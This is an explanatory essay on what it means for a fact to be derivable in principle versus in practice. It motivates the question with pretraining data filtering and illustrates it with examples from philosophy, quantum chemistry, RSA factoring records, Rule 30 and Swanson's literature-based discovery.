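# Derivable in Principle, Derivable in Practice: How Far It Depends on the Reasoner

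## What does it mean to say that a fact can be derived?

Pretraining data filtering removes chosen text, usually text containing hazardous technical knowledge, from the corpus on which developers first train a language model, so that the model does not learn what the text contains. Developers could instead train on everything and remove the knowledge afterwards, but Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that existing "unlearning" methods often leave some of the content behind or damage other abilities.

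In their own procedure, which they tried out at the AI company Anthropic, a classifier (a small language model they had tuned on labelled examples) gave every document in the corpus a harmfulness score. They discarded the documents that scored above a threshold and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. A stricter threshold removes more harmful material, but also more harmless material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a method that uses less computation, in which a blocklist picks out suspect documents and only those go on to a classifier. The classifier stage took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens, the words or fragments of words that a model reads as single units. It uses medicine as a harmless stand-in for the dangerous material. The goal is a model that is as bad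 as possible at medicine but about as good as before at neighbouring subjects such as biology.

Much of medicine follows from biology. If a developer deletes every page of training data that explains why a dehydrated patient's pulse races, but keeps the chapters on blood volume and the heart, a capable model may still work out the explanation. The developer would then have lost some text and achieved very little. Chen and colleagues note that general science has both good and bad uses, and they call it an open question how far a data intervention can target the harmful information.

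A model can also derive a missing fact from hints scattered across its training data. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a language model on a corpus containing only distances between an unknown city and other, known cities. Although no document in the corpus identified the city, the model could afterwards state that it was Paris and use that fact to answer further questions, with no worked examples in the prompt and no written-out reasoning.

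This problem motivates one proposed rule for filtering, which is to remove only the facts that a model could not work out from the general science left in. The rule is attractive because filtering can also remove useful knowledge. When Chen and colleagues made their filter too aggressive, the main losses were in ordinary chemistry and biology, and there is little point in accepting such losses to remove facts the model can work out anyway. But the rule depends on the words "could not work out", which mean very little until someone specifies who is doing the working out, and with what.

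### The definition

From here on, a fact F is derivable by a reasoner R if R, with background knowledge K and experimental access E, has a probability of at least p of working it out within a budget B.

R is whatever does the deriving: a person, a team, a program or a language model, with or without tools. K is everything R holds before it starts, which for a language model includes what it learned from the text left in its training data. E is the observations, measurements and interventions that R can make or order, and B is the computing steps, time, memory or money that R may use. The probability p is needed because a language model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next, and because a blind guess sometimes succeeds. Guessing alone earns 25% on the multiple-choice questions that Chen and colleagues used, so they counted only a model's score above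 that level.

A fact is derivable in practice when all five have values and R does reach F. Calling it derivable in principle removes the limit on B and replaces R with an ideal reasoner that has unlimited time and memory and makes no mistakes. K and E must still be specified. The claim is that a particular set of premises fixes F and that the ideal reasoner would reach F from them without observing anything new, so it is incomplete until someone lists the premises and says which observations count among them.

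### Laplace's demon and Broad's archangel

The idea of an ideal reasoner is old, and its inventors were more careful about the premises than the people who now borrow it. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), imagined an intelligence for which "nothing would be uncertain", past or future. Later writers named it Laplace's demon. Laplace gives it a vast power of analysis, so B does not limit it. He also gives it knowledge of all the forces in nature, which belongs to K, and the position of every thing in the universe at one instant, which is a vast amount of E. Without the forces or the positions, the demon could not predict anything, however long it calculated.

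Laplace thought the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from such an intelligence, and that astronomy gave a feeble idea of it. His example is Halley's comet. Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet, and announced that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then worked out, by "immense calculations", how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun around the beginning of April 1759. Laplace counts the prediction as verified. The comet passed closest to the sun in mid-March, so whether Clairaut derived the fact depends on how precisely one states F.

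A few pages later, Laplace gives an example in which the probability changes with K alone. One of three urns, A, B and C, holds only black balls and the other two hold only white, and someone is about to draw from C. The chance of a black ball is one third for a person who knows only this, one half for a person who also knows that A holds white balls, and one for a person who knows that both A and B do, although the contents of C are the same in each case.

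The English philosopher C. D. Broad separated two parts of the idealisation in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). He asked whether chemistry is "mechanistic", meaning that the properties of every compound follow from the structure of its atoms and from general laws. Clocks are mechanistic in this sense, because a man who has never seen one can predict how it will behave if he is told how it is built and has learned the mechanics of springs and rigid bodies from other things. If chemistry works the same way, it should be "theoretically" possible to deduce how a substance behaves without a sample of it. Broad says "theoretically" because the mathematics might be too hard for anyone, so he replaces the atomic physicist Ernest Rutherford with a "mathematical archangel". Chemists also cannot see atoms and have to infer their structure from the behaviour of matter in bulk, so Broad's archangel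 can also perceive atoms "as easily as we can perceive hay-stacks". In the terms used here, Broad first lifts B and then widens E.

He next asks what the archangel would still miss, using ammonia as the test case. From the structure of atoms, the archangel could deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen combine when an electric discharge passes through the mixture, that the compound has three hydrogen atoms to one nitrogen atom, and that it is a gas that dissolves readily in water. The archangel could also follow the changes in the lining of the nose and in the olfactory nerves, but would not know that a smell came with them "unless someone told him so or he had smelled it for himself". Being told would add to K, and smelling it would exercise E.

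Broad's treatment of silver chloride bears more directly on derivability than his claim about smells, which philosophers still debate as a question about consciousness. Broad wrote in 1925 that no known general law led from the properties of silver and of chlorine to those of their compound, and that the only way to learn the compound's properties was to study samples. He called such properties emergent if they could not be deduced even in theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charlie Dunbar Broad*, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim objected in 1948 that emergence only reflects how much people know at a given time and is not a trait of the phenomena. Broad had allowed that, in particular cases, a property might seem emergent only because of poor knowledge of microscopic structure or poor mathematics.

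Later developments in chemistry favour Hempel and Oppenheim. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to explain the bond in the hydrogen molecule, and chemists now routinely calculate properties of compounds that nobody has made. A chemist in 1925 might have called those properties underivable, but they were underivable only from the physics of the time. Anyone who lists facts that "cannot be derived" risks the same mistake, because it is very hard to tell, using only K, whether the world leaves a fact undetermined or K lacks a law needed to derive it.

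### Deduction, induction and inference to an explanation

The definition leaves open how R gets from K to F. Philosophers usually divide inferences into deduction, induction and abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011, revised 2025) explains that the premises of a deduction guarantee its conclusion. Induction relies on statistics. If 96% of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, then she very probably speaks both. In abduction, which most philosophers now take to mean inference to the best explanation, the reasoner chooses the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. In the nineteenth century, the orbit of Uranus departed from the path that Newton's theory predicted for a solar system of seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed an eighth planet as the explanation,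 and astronomers found that planet, Neptune, soon afterward.

Adams and Leverrier's evidence did not prove that Neptune existed, since a fault in Newton's theory would also have explained Uranus's orbit. Neptune's existence was therefore not strictly derivable in principle from what they knew, yet they still derived it in practice. This looks paradoxical only if one assumes that everything derivable in practice is also derivable in principle. An ideal reasoner limited to strict proof could not have reached their conclusion, and a filtering rule based only on what a model can prove would overlook much of what scientists actually do.

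However, abduction is limited by R, because the reasoner can choose only among explanations it has thought of. The best of these may be, in the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's phrase, "the best of a bad lot". Leverrier used the same reasoning again when he proposed another unseen planet, closer to the sun, to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit. There was no such planet. The correct explanation was Einstein's general relativity, which nobody could have proposed in Leverrier's lifetime, so spending more time comparing the available hypotheses would not have helped.

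New information never invalidates a deduction, but it can invalidate an abduction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone sees two men jogging together after a row that had ended their friendship, and concludes that they have made up. That conclusion is no longer justified once she learns that they are former business partners with money matters to settle. Filtering out text can therefore only shrink the set of facts that a model could in principle deduce, but it might occasionally make a correct conjecture easier to reach, if the deleted pages contained evidence that seemed to count against it. This is probably rare, but it means we can't assume that less text leads to fewer inferences.

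### Systematic and arbitrary facts

Some facts cannot be derived. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes systematic facts, whose truth follows from rules, from arbitrary facts, whose truth does not. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic, so a model that has learned how to compare numbers will get it right even if no training document compared those two. The fact that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary, so people can know it only by seeing it or hearing it from someone who did.

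Kalai and Vempala drew the distinction to explain why language models make things up. Their argument concerns calibrated models, whose probabilities match real frequencies. If many of the arbitrary facts in a training set appear there exactly once, the set must have missed many more. Statisticians have long used the share of items seen once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. A calibrated model therefore gives about that much probability to statements it has never seen. False statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. If half of the posts about people's lunches appear only once, the model will invent about half of the lunches it reports.

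This is fairly good news for filtering. If it removes every trace of Alexa Wilkins's sandwich from the training data, the model can still guess plausible lunches, but it can only guess hers by luck.

The proof assumes, however, that all unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true, which is not the case in science. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object that discoveries fit neither class cleanly, because they often begin as abductive guesses. They posit a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible without settling, each true with a probability between two bounds, α and β. A model that draws its statements from the frontier should then produce between α/(1−α) and β/(1−β) true statements for every false one. If both bounds are one half, it should produce one discovery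 per falsehood. The model can propose such facts from K, but it needs E to determine which proposals are right.

### Four facts to carry along

The prime factors of a large number are completely systematic, because arithmetic fixes them. K need only contain schoolbook arithmetic, and E can be empty. A patient person can factor 8,051 by trying the primes in order, and will reach 83 on the twenty-third attempt (the other factor is 97). For the product of two 300-digit primes, the same method would need more steps than any computer could ever take. K and E are the same in both cases, so the difference is entirely due to B.

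People learned with a thermometer that water boils at about 100 °C at ordinary atmospheric pressure. The archangel could presumably derive this without one, given quantum mechanics, the structure of the two atoms and a definition of the Celsius scale, which is a human convention. An engineer with a table of water's vapour pressure at lower temperatures could extrapolate to a good answer in minutes. A chemist whose K instead contained the boiling points of water's close relatives might go badly wrong. Hydrogen telluride, hydrogen selenide and hydrogen sulfide boil at roughly −2, −41 and −60 °C, so the boiling point falls as the molecule gets lighter. Water is the lightest of the family, so by induction it should boil somewhere below −60 °C. The induction fails because the trend doesn't account for the unusually strong attraction between water molecules.

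A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. For many proteins, the sequence of the chain and the physics of its surroundings determine that shape. Working it out from the physics alone takes an enormous amount of computation, and for decades biologists mostly found shapes by experiment, for instance by scattering X-rays off crystals. DeepMind's AI program AlphaFold now predicts many of them from the sequence with no new experiment. It learned to do this from well over a hundred thousand shapes that experimenters had already published, so its E is zero, but its K includes the results of other people's experiments.

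The capital of a country is arbitrary. Canberra cannot be derived from physics or geography, and a reasoner who tried to infer Australia's capital from the size of its cities would answer Sydney. The proposed rule would remove this fact because general science does not contain it. But a corpus also holds indirect evidence of the capital, such as embassy addresses and news reports about where parliament sat. A filter that caught only the sentences naming Canberra as the capital would leave that evidence in place, and a model could infer the capital from it in one easy step, much as the model in *Connecting the Dots* inferred Paris. So K has to include everything left in the corpus, because a test of derivability based only on general science would wrongly count Canberra as safely removed.

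## When does the cost of computation put a fact out of reach?

In 1929, four years after Broad had found no law that would yield the properties of silver chloride, the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind "a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry" were completely known. The only difficulty, he wrote in the same passage, which the University of Rochester reprints in its physics course notes, was that applying them exactly led to equations too complicated to solve. Dirac was a little too confident, since he thought relativity made no difference to ordinary chemistry, and it turns out to explain why gold is yellow. But if he was broadly right, the obstacle to deriving the properties of silver chloride was now B rather than K.

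### What an exact answer costs

In quantum mechanics, a particle with two levels, "up" and "down", has an amplitude for each level, a complex number whose squared size gives the probability of finding the particle there. Two such particles have four arrangements, and an exact description needs an amplitude for each one. This is because the particles can be entangled, meaning that no separate descriptions of the two capture how they are correlated. Three particles need eight amplitudes, and n particles need 2ⁿ. For 50 particles that is about 10¹⁵ amplitudes, which would fill roughly 18 petabytes, and a 51st particle would double the storage needed. For 300 particles, the number of amplitudes exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

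The figure 2ⁿ describes the work required by one method, writing down the whole state, so it doesn't show that every method needs that much. A chemist usually wants only a few numbers from the state, such as its energy. Similarly, fifty tossed coins have 2⁵⁰ possible outcomes, but we can calculate the chance of at least thirty heads without listing them all. Dirac called for approximate methods that would explain the main features of complex atoms without too much computation.

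The crudest approximation ignores entanglement and gives each particle its own pair of amplitudes, so 50 particles need 100 numbers. Hartree-Fock theory similarly treats each electron as moving in the average field of the others. It often gets the shape of a molecule about right, but it can be badly wrong when a bond breaks, because the way electrons avoid one another then matters a great deal. Tensor-network methods keep a limited amount of entanglement. For a chain of 50 particles, a typical version stores two 100-by-100 tables per particle, or a million numbers in total. This works very well for the lowest-energy states of many chains, but poorly for states in which distant particles are heavily entangled.

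Density functional theory, which chemists use more than any other method of this kind, replaces the amplitudes with the density of electrons at each point in space. On a grid with 100 points along each side, the density takes a million numbers to describe, however many electrons there are. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the density in principle determines the lowest energy. But nobody knows the exact formula for calculating that energy from the density, so chemists use approximate formulas, which are less reliable for the weak attractions between molecules. When McGrath and colleagues used one of them in 2006 to compute the boiling point of water, they got 350 kelvin, or about 77 °C. That is much more accurate than the chemist's extrapolation from hydrogen sulfide, but less accurate than the engineer's result from a table of vapour pressures.

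So B depends on the accuracy that F requires. Deriving "water boils somewhere between 50 and 150 °C" takes far less computation than deriving "water boils at 100 °C". Some systems may also have no efficient method. Complexity theorists have shown that finding the lowest energy of an arbitrary system of interacting particles is among the hardest problems whose answers a quantum computer can check. Most of them expect, but have not proved, that even a quantum computer would need exponential time in the worst cases.

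### Hard to find, easy to check

Factoring is a simpler case because approximation does not help. The number 8,051 is divisible by 83, and an estimate of 82 is no use. In 1991 RSA Security published a list of large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and challenged people to factor them. Cook's *New RSA number factored* gives one of these, the 260-digit RSA-260, and the two 130-digit primes that the engineer Eric Lu found in September 2026. Anyone can check Lu's answer by multiplying. The primes end in 581 and 379, and 581 × 379 is 220,199, which ends in the same three digits as RSA-260. A computer can check the other 257 digits in well under a second.

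Finding the primes took considerably longer. Trying every prime in order, the method that took 23 attempts on 8,051, would take about 10¹²⁷ attempts on RSA-260. Even 8,051 can be factored faster by noticing that it is 49 less than 8,100. That makes it 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. The number field sieve, the best method known for large numbers without special structure, builds on the same idea. It looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the target number. To build them, it collects billions of small relations, each fairly easy to find, and uses linear algebra to choose a set that multiply together into squares. Lu's run produced 13.85 billion relations, of which 8.3 billion were distinct, and the resulting table had about 656 million rows. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), the whole computation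 used about 4,900 GPU-days (days of work by a single graphics processor), and Lu put its cost at about $414,000.

*Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring results, lists RSA-896 as the largest RSA challenge number factored by 1 December 2026. It has 896 binary digits, or 270 decimal digits. Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, set the record in September with help from the company's model Claude. The work took ten days on up to 2,048 graphics processors (GPUs), or about 30 GPU-years. In November, Lu factored RSA-270, which also has 270 decimal digits but is one binary digit shorter.

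The record in 2020 was RSA-250, which took about 2,700 core-years on tens of thousands of machines, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020). Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on that computation, told Scientific American (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*) that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation. Core-years and GPU-years are not directly comparable, but Lu estimated that he had cut the practical cost of the sieving stage about tenfold. Neither he nor Weis had a new algorithm, and most of the improvement came from moving existing software to graphics processors. Weis stressed that his work did not significantly speed up the method itself, according to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* (2026).

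For a large number N, the number of steps in the sieve grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

This growth is slower than exponential in the number of digits, but still very fast. *Is RSA broken?* uses the formula to estimate that RSA-2048, which has 617 decimal digits, would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times as much work as RSA-896, or around 10¹² GPU-years. The formula leaves out memory limits and smaller terms, so the estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten.

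However, nobody has proved that factoring large numbers must take a lot of computation, even on ordinary computers. In 1994 Peter Shor found an algorithm that would factor them quickly on a quantum computer, if someone built one large and reliable enough. Chip.pl's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut?* (2026) gives the falling estimates of what breaking RSA-2048 would need: about 20 million physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) in 2019, under a million in 2025, and now 22,593 qubits running for just over three days. No such machine exists, and the newest figure comes from an unreviewed analysis by Alice & Bob, a company that makes quantum hardware and has an interest in the answer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) describes how rumours spread in November 2026 that an AI company had found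 a fast factoring algorithm for ordinary computers, but nobody has confirmed them.

Easy checking matters for derivability because it lets a reasoner turn a small chance of success into a large one. Suppose a model reaches the right answer on 1% of its attempts. After 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the model can check its answers, it can pick out the right one, so p rises from 0.01 to about 0.95 while B rises 300-fold. If it can't, it has no good way to choose among them. Arithmetic alone is enough to check the proposed factors of a number, but checking a proposed boiling point usually takes a measurement.

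### Logical omniscience

Many formal theories of knowledge leave out B. In the possible-worlds account, which Jaakko Hintikka developed in 1962, a person knows a statement if it is true in every world compatible with her information. The factors of RSA-2048 are the same in every possible world, so on this account everybody knows them, even people who have never heard of the number. Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* gives the usual definition of this problem, which is that agents in such models know every tautology and every logical consequence of what they know.

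They compare four ways around it. The syntactic approach lists the sentences an agent knows. A second approach adds that the agent must be aware of a statement to know it. A third admits impossible worlds, such as those in which 83 × 97 is not 8,051, so that someone who has not done the multiplication can consider them possible. Algorithmic knowledge, the closest of the four to derivability in practice, gives the agent a procedure and counts as known only what the procedure can compute.

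Whether such a procedure should reach a consequence has to depend on the total computation required by all the steps leading to it. It isn't enough to say that people know the easy consequences, those one short step away. If a person always knows whatever is one step from what she already knows, then she also knows what is two steps away, and eventually what is a billion steps away.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that complexity theory, the study of the time, memory and other resources that problems require, bears directly on what it means to know something. He rejects the common view that efficiency is only a practical matter once something is known to be computable. When he wrote, the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1, which has about 13 million digits. "The next prime after that one" also picks out exactly one number, but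 nobody would call that number known. Aaronson's explanation is that we have an efficient procedure for printing the digits of the first number (in binary it is a row of 43,112,609 ones) but not the second.

This is a good reply to logical omniscience, although the word "efficient" needs some care. Complexity theorists usually call a procedure efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. That definition describes a method's behavior over a whole family of problems, and a single fact belongs to more than one family. It also counts a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps as efficient, even though such a method would be useless. Derivability in practice avoids both problems by stating B as an actual quantity, such as 30 GPU-years. A filtering rule that left B out would treat the factors of RSA-2048 as already available to any model that can do schoolbook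 arithmetic.

### Rule 30

Factoring is hard with known methods, but someone might still find a faster one. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software developer, has argued since the 1980s that many processes have no shortcut. He calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with substantially less work than running it step by step.

His favourite example is Rule 30, a cellular automaton, which is a row of black and white cells that changes in steps. To find the new colour of a cell, look at the cell and its right-hand neighbour. If both are white, the cell copies its left-hand neighbour; otherwise it takes the opposite colour to its left-hand neighbour. All the cells change at once. Starting from a single black cell, with 1 for black and 0 for white, the first rows are:

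```
row 0          1
row 1        1 1 1
row 2      1 1 0 0 1
row 3    1 1 0 1 1 1 1
row 4  1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

In row 0 the centre cell is black, so it takes the opposite colour to its white left-hand neighbour and stays black. The cell to the left of the centre is white but has a black cell on its right, so it also takes the opposite colour to its white left-hand neighbour and turns black. The cell to the right of the centre is white and has a white cell on its right, so it copies the black centre. Row 1 therefore has three black cells. The centre cell is still black but now has a black cell on its left, so it turns white in row 2.

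Parts of the pattern are predictable. From row 2 onwards, each row begins 1 1 0 and the fourth cell alternates between 0 and 1, so anyone can tell that the fourth cell of row one million is white. But the centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and Wolfram found no repeating pattern in the billion cells he computed. The rule and the starting row are known exactly, so the difficulty of predicting this column doesn't come from the small measurement errors that spoil weather forecasts.

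Finding the centre cell of row n by direct simulation takes on the order of n² cell updates. Some rules allow a much quicker method. In Rule 90, each new cell is black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. The pattern that grows from one black cell is Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers in black, and a cell's colour follows from comparing the binary digits of its row and position. For a cell in row one million, this takes about twenty comparisons. Rule 90 is therefore reducible, although it looks no simpler than Rule 30 when written down.

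Irreducible computations certainly exist. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers can solve more problems when they have more time, so that, for instance, some problems that take n³ steps have no solution in n² steps. Most of the problems known to have such minimum costs were built for the proofs, but chess supplies a more natural one. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given position takes exponentially more time as the board grows, provided the game has no rule that ends long games as draws. This says nothing about the ordinary 8-by-8 board. Its starting position has one true verdict, and a very short program could print that verdict at once if anyone knew what it was. (Complexity measures that charge for running time try to deal with this sort of program.)

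Nobody has a comparable proof for Rule 30. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered money for answers to three questions about the centre column that he had been wondering about for more than 35 years. Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram Announces $30,000 in Prizes in Rule 30 Contest* lists the questions, with a $10,000 prize for each: whether the column ever starts repeating, whether black and white appear equally often on average, and whether computing the nth cell takes work at least proportional to n. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have answered any of them.

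Erica Jen partly answered the first by proving that two neighbouring columns can't both settle into repetition. If they did, applying the rule sideways would give the column to their left, which would repeat in the same way, as would every column further left. But a column far enough to the left stays white for longer than a whole cycle before the pattern reaches it. If it repeated, it would have to stay white forever, yet it turns black when the pattern arrives.

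Even a "yes" to the third question would not show that Rule 30 is irreducible in the strict sense. Direct simulation of row one million takes about 10¹² updates, and a "yes" would establish only that at least about 10⁶ steps are necessary. A method could therefore still be a million times faster than simulation. Another open problem is whether Rule 30 is universal, meaning that it could carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* lists this among the field's most striking unsolved problems. Wolfram's assistant Matthew Cook proved that a different rule, Rule 110, is universal. Wolfram claims more generally that almost every process that isn't obviously simple is as computationally powerful as any other, but this is a conjecture.

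### Weak emergence and coarser questions

The philosopher Mark Bedau used the same idea to revise Broad's notion of emergence, which covered only properties that even the archangel could not deduce. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), Bedau calls a property weakly emergent if it can be derived from a system's parts, the rules they follow and the outside conditions, but only by simulation. The archangel could derive such a property, but it too would have to work through every step.

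His examples include John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a square grid. One pattern in it, the R-pentomino, starts as five live cells and grows into a large, disorderly pattern. It settles down after 1,103 steps, which people learned by running it. The "glider gun" that Bill Gosper found in 1970 returns to its starting state every 30 steps and releases a small moving pattern each time. Someone who has simulated one cycle can show in a line that the number of live cells will grow forever. So whether a property is weakly emergent can depend on whether there is a shortcut that nobody has noticed yet.

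In 2004, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld argued that even if a process is irreducible, the questions scientists ask about it may take little computation to answer. They studied the 256 simplest cellular automata, the family that contains Rules 30, 90 and 110. For each rule, they grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell that kept only some of the block's information, and looked for a new rule that the coarser cells would obey. The new rule had to be exact, so that running the original rule and then grouping the cells gave the same result as grouping the cells first and then running the new rule.

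They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. One of these was Rule 110, which is universal and so has no general shortcut, but has a coarse version simple enough to predict. Coarse versions no longer determine the colours of individual cells, however, and what they keep is sometimes rather dull. They found nothing for the other 16 rules, including Rule 30, but they had tried only small blocks, so a coarse description of Rule 30 might still exist.

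Physics depends on coarse answers. Nobody could follow the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in a litre of boiling water, but the boiling point doesn't depend on what each one is doing. Anyone who claims that a fact takes too much computation to derive needs to specify exactly which fact, because even within the same system, predicting where one molecule will be in a minute takes far more computation than predicting whether the water will be boiling.

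### Questions that no budget can settle

Anyone can find the outcome of an irreducible process by computing enough steps. An undecidable question is harder to settle. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether it will eventually stop. Running the program will reveal that it stops, if it does, but if it never stops, the person watching may never have grounds to conclude that it won't.

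The Game of Life raises both decidable and undecidable questions. With enough computation, we can work out what the grid will look like after a million steps. But no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever die out, because patterns in the game can imitate any computer program.

*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015), by Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf, proves that a question in quantum physics is undecidable. The spectral gap is the difference in energy between the lowest state of a material and the states just above it. A material is gapped if a definite gap remains as it grows without limit; otherwise its energy levels can run together continuously. The paper considers particles on a square grid, with the same simple interaction between each pair of neighbours. It shows how to choose the interaction so that the lowest state encodes the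 running of a computer program, and whether there is a gap depends on whether the program stops. A general procedure for finding gaps would then solve Turing's halting problem, so none exists. It also follows that for some particular materials of this kind, the standard axioms of mathematics do not settle whether there is a gap.

This result shows that the phrase "derivable in principle" is slightly ambiguous. The description of the grid determines whether it has a gap, but an ideal reasoner limited to finitely many steps, however many, is not guaranteed to find out. For most purposes the ambiguity doesn't matter, because the result applies to an infinite grid whose particles each have an enormous number of levels. Someone with enough time can compute the gap of any finite piece to any accuracy. The facts about real substances that a developer might want to filter concern finite samples,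 and the obstacle to deriving them is the amount of computation required.

### The minimum cost and who can pay it

An irreducible process requires every reasoner to take at least a minimum number of steps, because there is no shortcut for even a brilliant one to find. But whether a reasoner can complete those steps depends on the reasoner. Suppose Rule 30 has no shortcut, and finding the centre cell of row one million takes 10¹² updates. A person with a pencil making one update a second would need about 32,000 years, while a laptop making a billion a second would need about 17 minutes. For row 10¹⁵, even a machine making 10¹⁸ updates a second would need tens of thousands of years.

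Tools can matter more than intelligence here. A language model performs a fixed amount of computation before it produces each token, so it could not compute a million rows of Rule 30 if it had to answer immediately. With access to a computer, the same model could write and run a ten-line program to do it.

Spending more on processors does not always make a computation finish sooner. Weis could finish 30 GPU-years of work in ten days because the sieve splits into pieces that thousands of processors can handle separately. In a direct simulation of Rule 30, different processors can update different parts of a row, but they cannot compute row 1,000 before row 999. For a process that is irreducible in the number of successive steps, a thousand processors might finish hardly any sooner than one, so B has to specify elapsed time as well as total computation.

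Most claims that a fact takes too much computation to derive are about the best method anyone has found, and people easily mistake the computation that method needs for the minimum. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe could have performed about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since the Big Bang. Trial division on RSA-260 would take more than a million times that many, so no physical reasoner could find its factors that way. Lu found them in about two weeks with a better method, and nobody knows how close his method is to the most efficient one possible.

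## How much depends on what the reasoner already knows?

The number field sieve was already part of Eric Lu's K, because John Pollard had proposed the idea behind it in 1988 and other mathematicians had been improving it for decades before Lu started. A mathematician in 1980 with the same graphics processors for the same two weeks would have had no hope of factoring RSA-260 using the methods then known. Better background knowledge can therefore substitute for an enormous budget. In medicine, the knowledge a reasoner lacks is sometimes already published.

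### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In people with Raynaud's syndrome, cold or emotional stress makes the small blood vessels of the fingers close up, which turns the fingers white and numb. By the mid-1980s, some medical articles had reported that these patients often had unusually viscous blood and platelets that clumped too easily. Other articles had reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. Anyone who read both sets could infer that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. Don Swanson, a physicist who taught at the University of Chicago's library school, was the first to publish that inference, in 1986. He called such cases "undiscovered public knowledge".

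Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on fish oil and the blood with 34 on how similar changes in the blood might relieve Raynaud's. He called the two literatures noninteractive, meaning that neither cited the other and other articles seldom or never cited them together. As Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) point out in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, this shows only that the idea that fish oil might relieve Raynaud's was missing from the printed record. Someone may well have thought of it and not written it down.

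Eugene Garfield, whose institute compiled the Science Citation Index, describes the search in Clarivate's *Linking literatures* (1994). Swanson began with the disease and noticed that "blood" was an important subheading in the index entries for it. He then looked for anything known to change the features of blood that were abnormal in these patients, and found fish oil. He used the citation index to check that no articles already linked the two subjects, and read both literatures to see whether the idea made medical sense. Garfield wrote this eight years later, after Swanson had turned the search into a systematic procedure, so the original search may have been less orderly than he describes.

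A specialist in Raynaud's and a specialist in fish oil each had half of the necessary K. Neither could have reached the hypothesis from that half by thinking harder, but a person with both halves could reach it in about a minute, without any new observation.

That is a hypothesis, however, and it took a trial to find out whether fish oil helps. Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil, without telling them which, and timed how long they could be exposed to cold before an attack. According to *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), the median time in the fish-oil group rose from about 31 minutes to about 47 after six weeks. Among patients who had Raynaud's and no related disease, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack in five of the eleven who took fish oil, against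 one of the nine who took olive oil. If fish oil did nothing, chance would produce a difference like that about one time in twenty, so this is fairly weak evidence. Patients whose Raynaud's came with another disease did not benefit, which the premises about viscous blood gave no reason to expect.

Swanson treated the trial as support for his method. But the trial's abstract does not mention him, and it gives a different example of a benefit, an improvement in how blood vessels respond when blood supply is low. The doctors may have reached the same hypothesis from different background knowledge.

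### Most connections lead nowhere

Swanson and the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program called Arrowsmith. The user picks two subjects, A and C, and the program lists every word that appears both in titles of articles on A and in titles of articles on C, except for about 5,000 words listed as unhelpful. A person then looks through the list for a B that might connect A to C. By 1996 the two had published seven such connections. One linked magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven intermediate subjects. Swanson and Smalheiser count more than twelve research groups that later reported evidence supporting that link.

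A chain of this kind may suggest a connection without settling whether its effect is good or bad. Clinical evidence had already suggested that indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease. Swanson and Smalheiser then found an indirect link suggesting that the drug might make patients' thinking worse. Both could be true, and reading more titles would not show which effect is larger.

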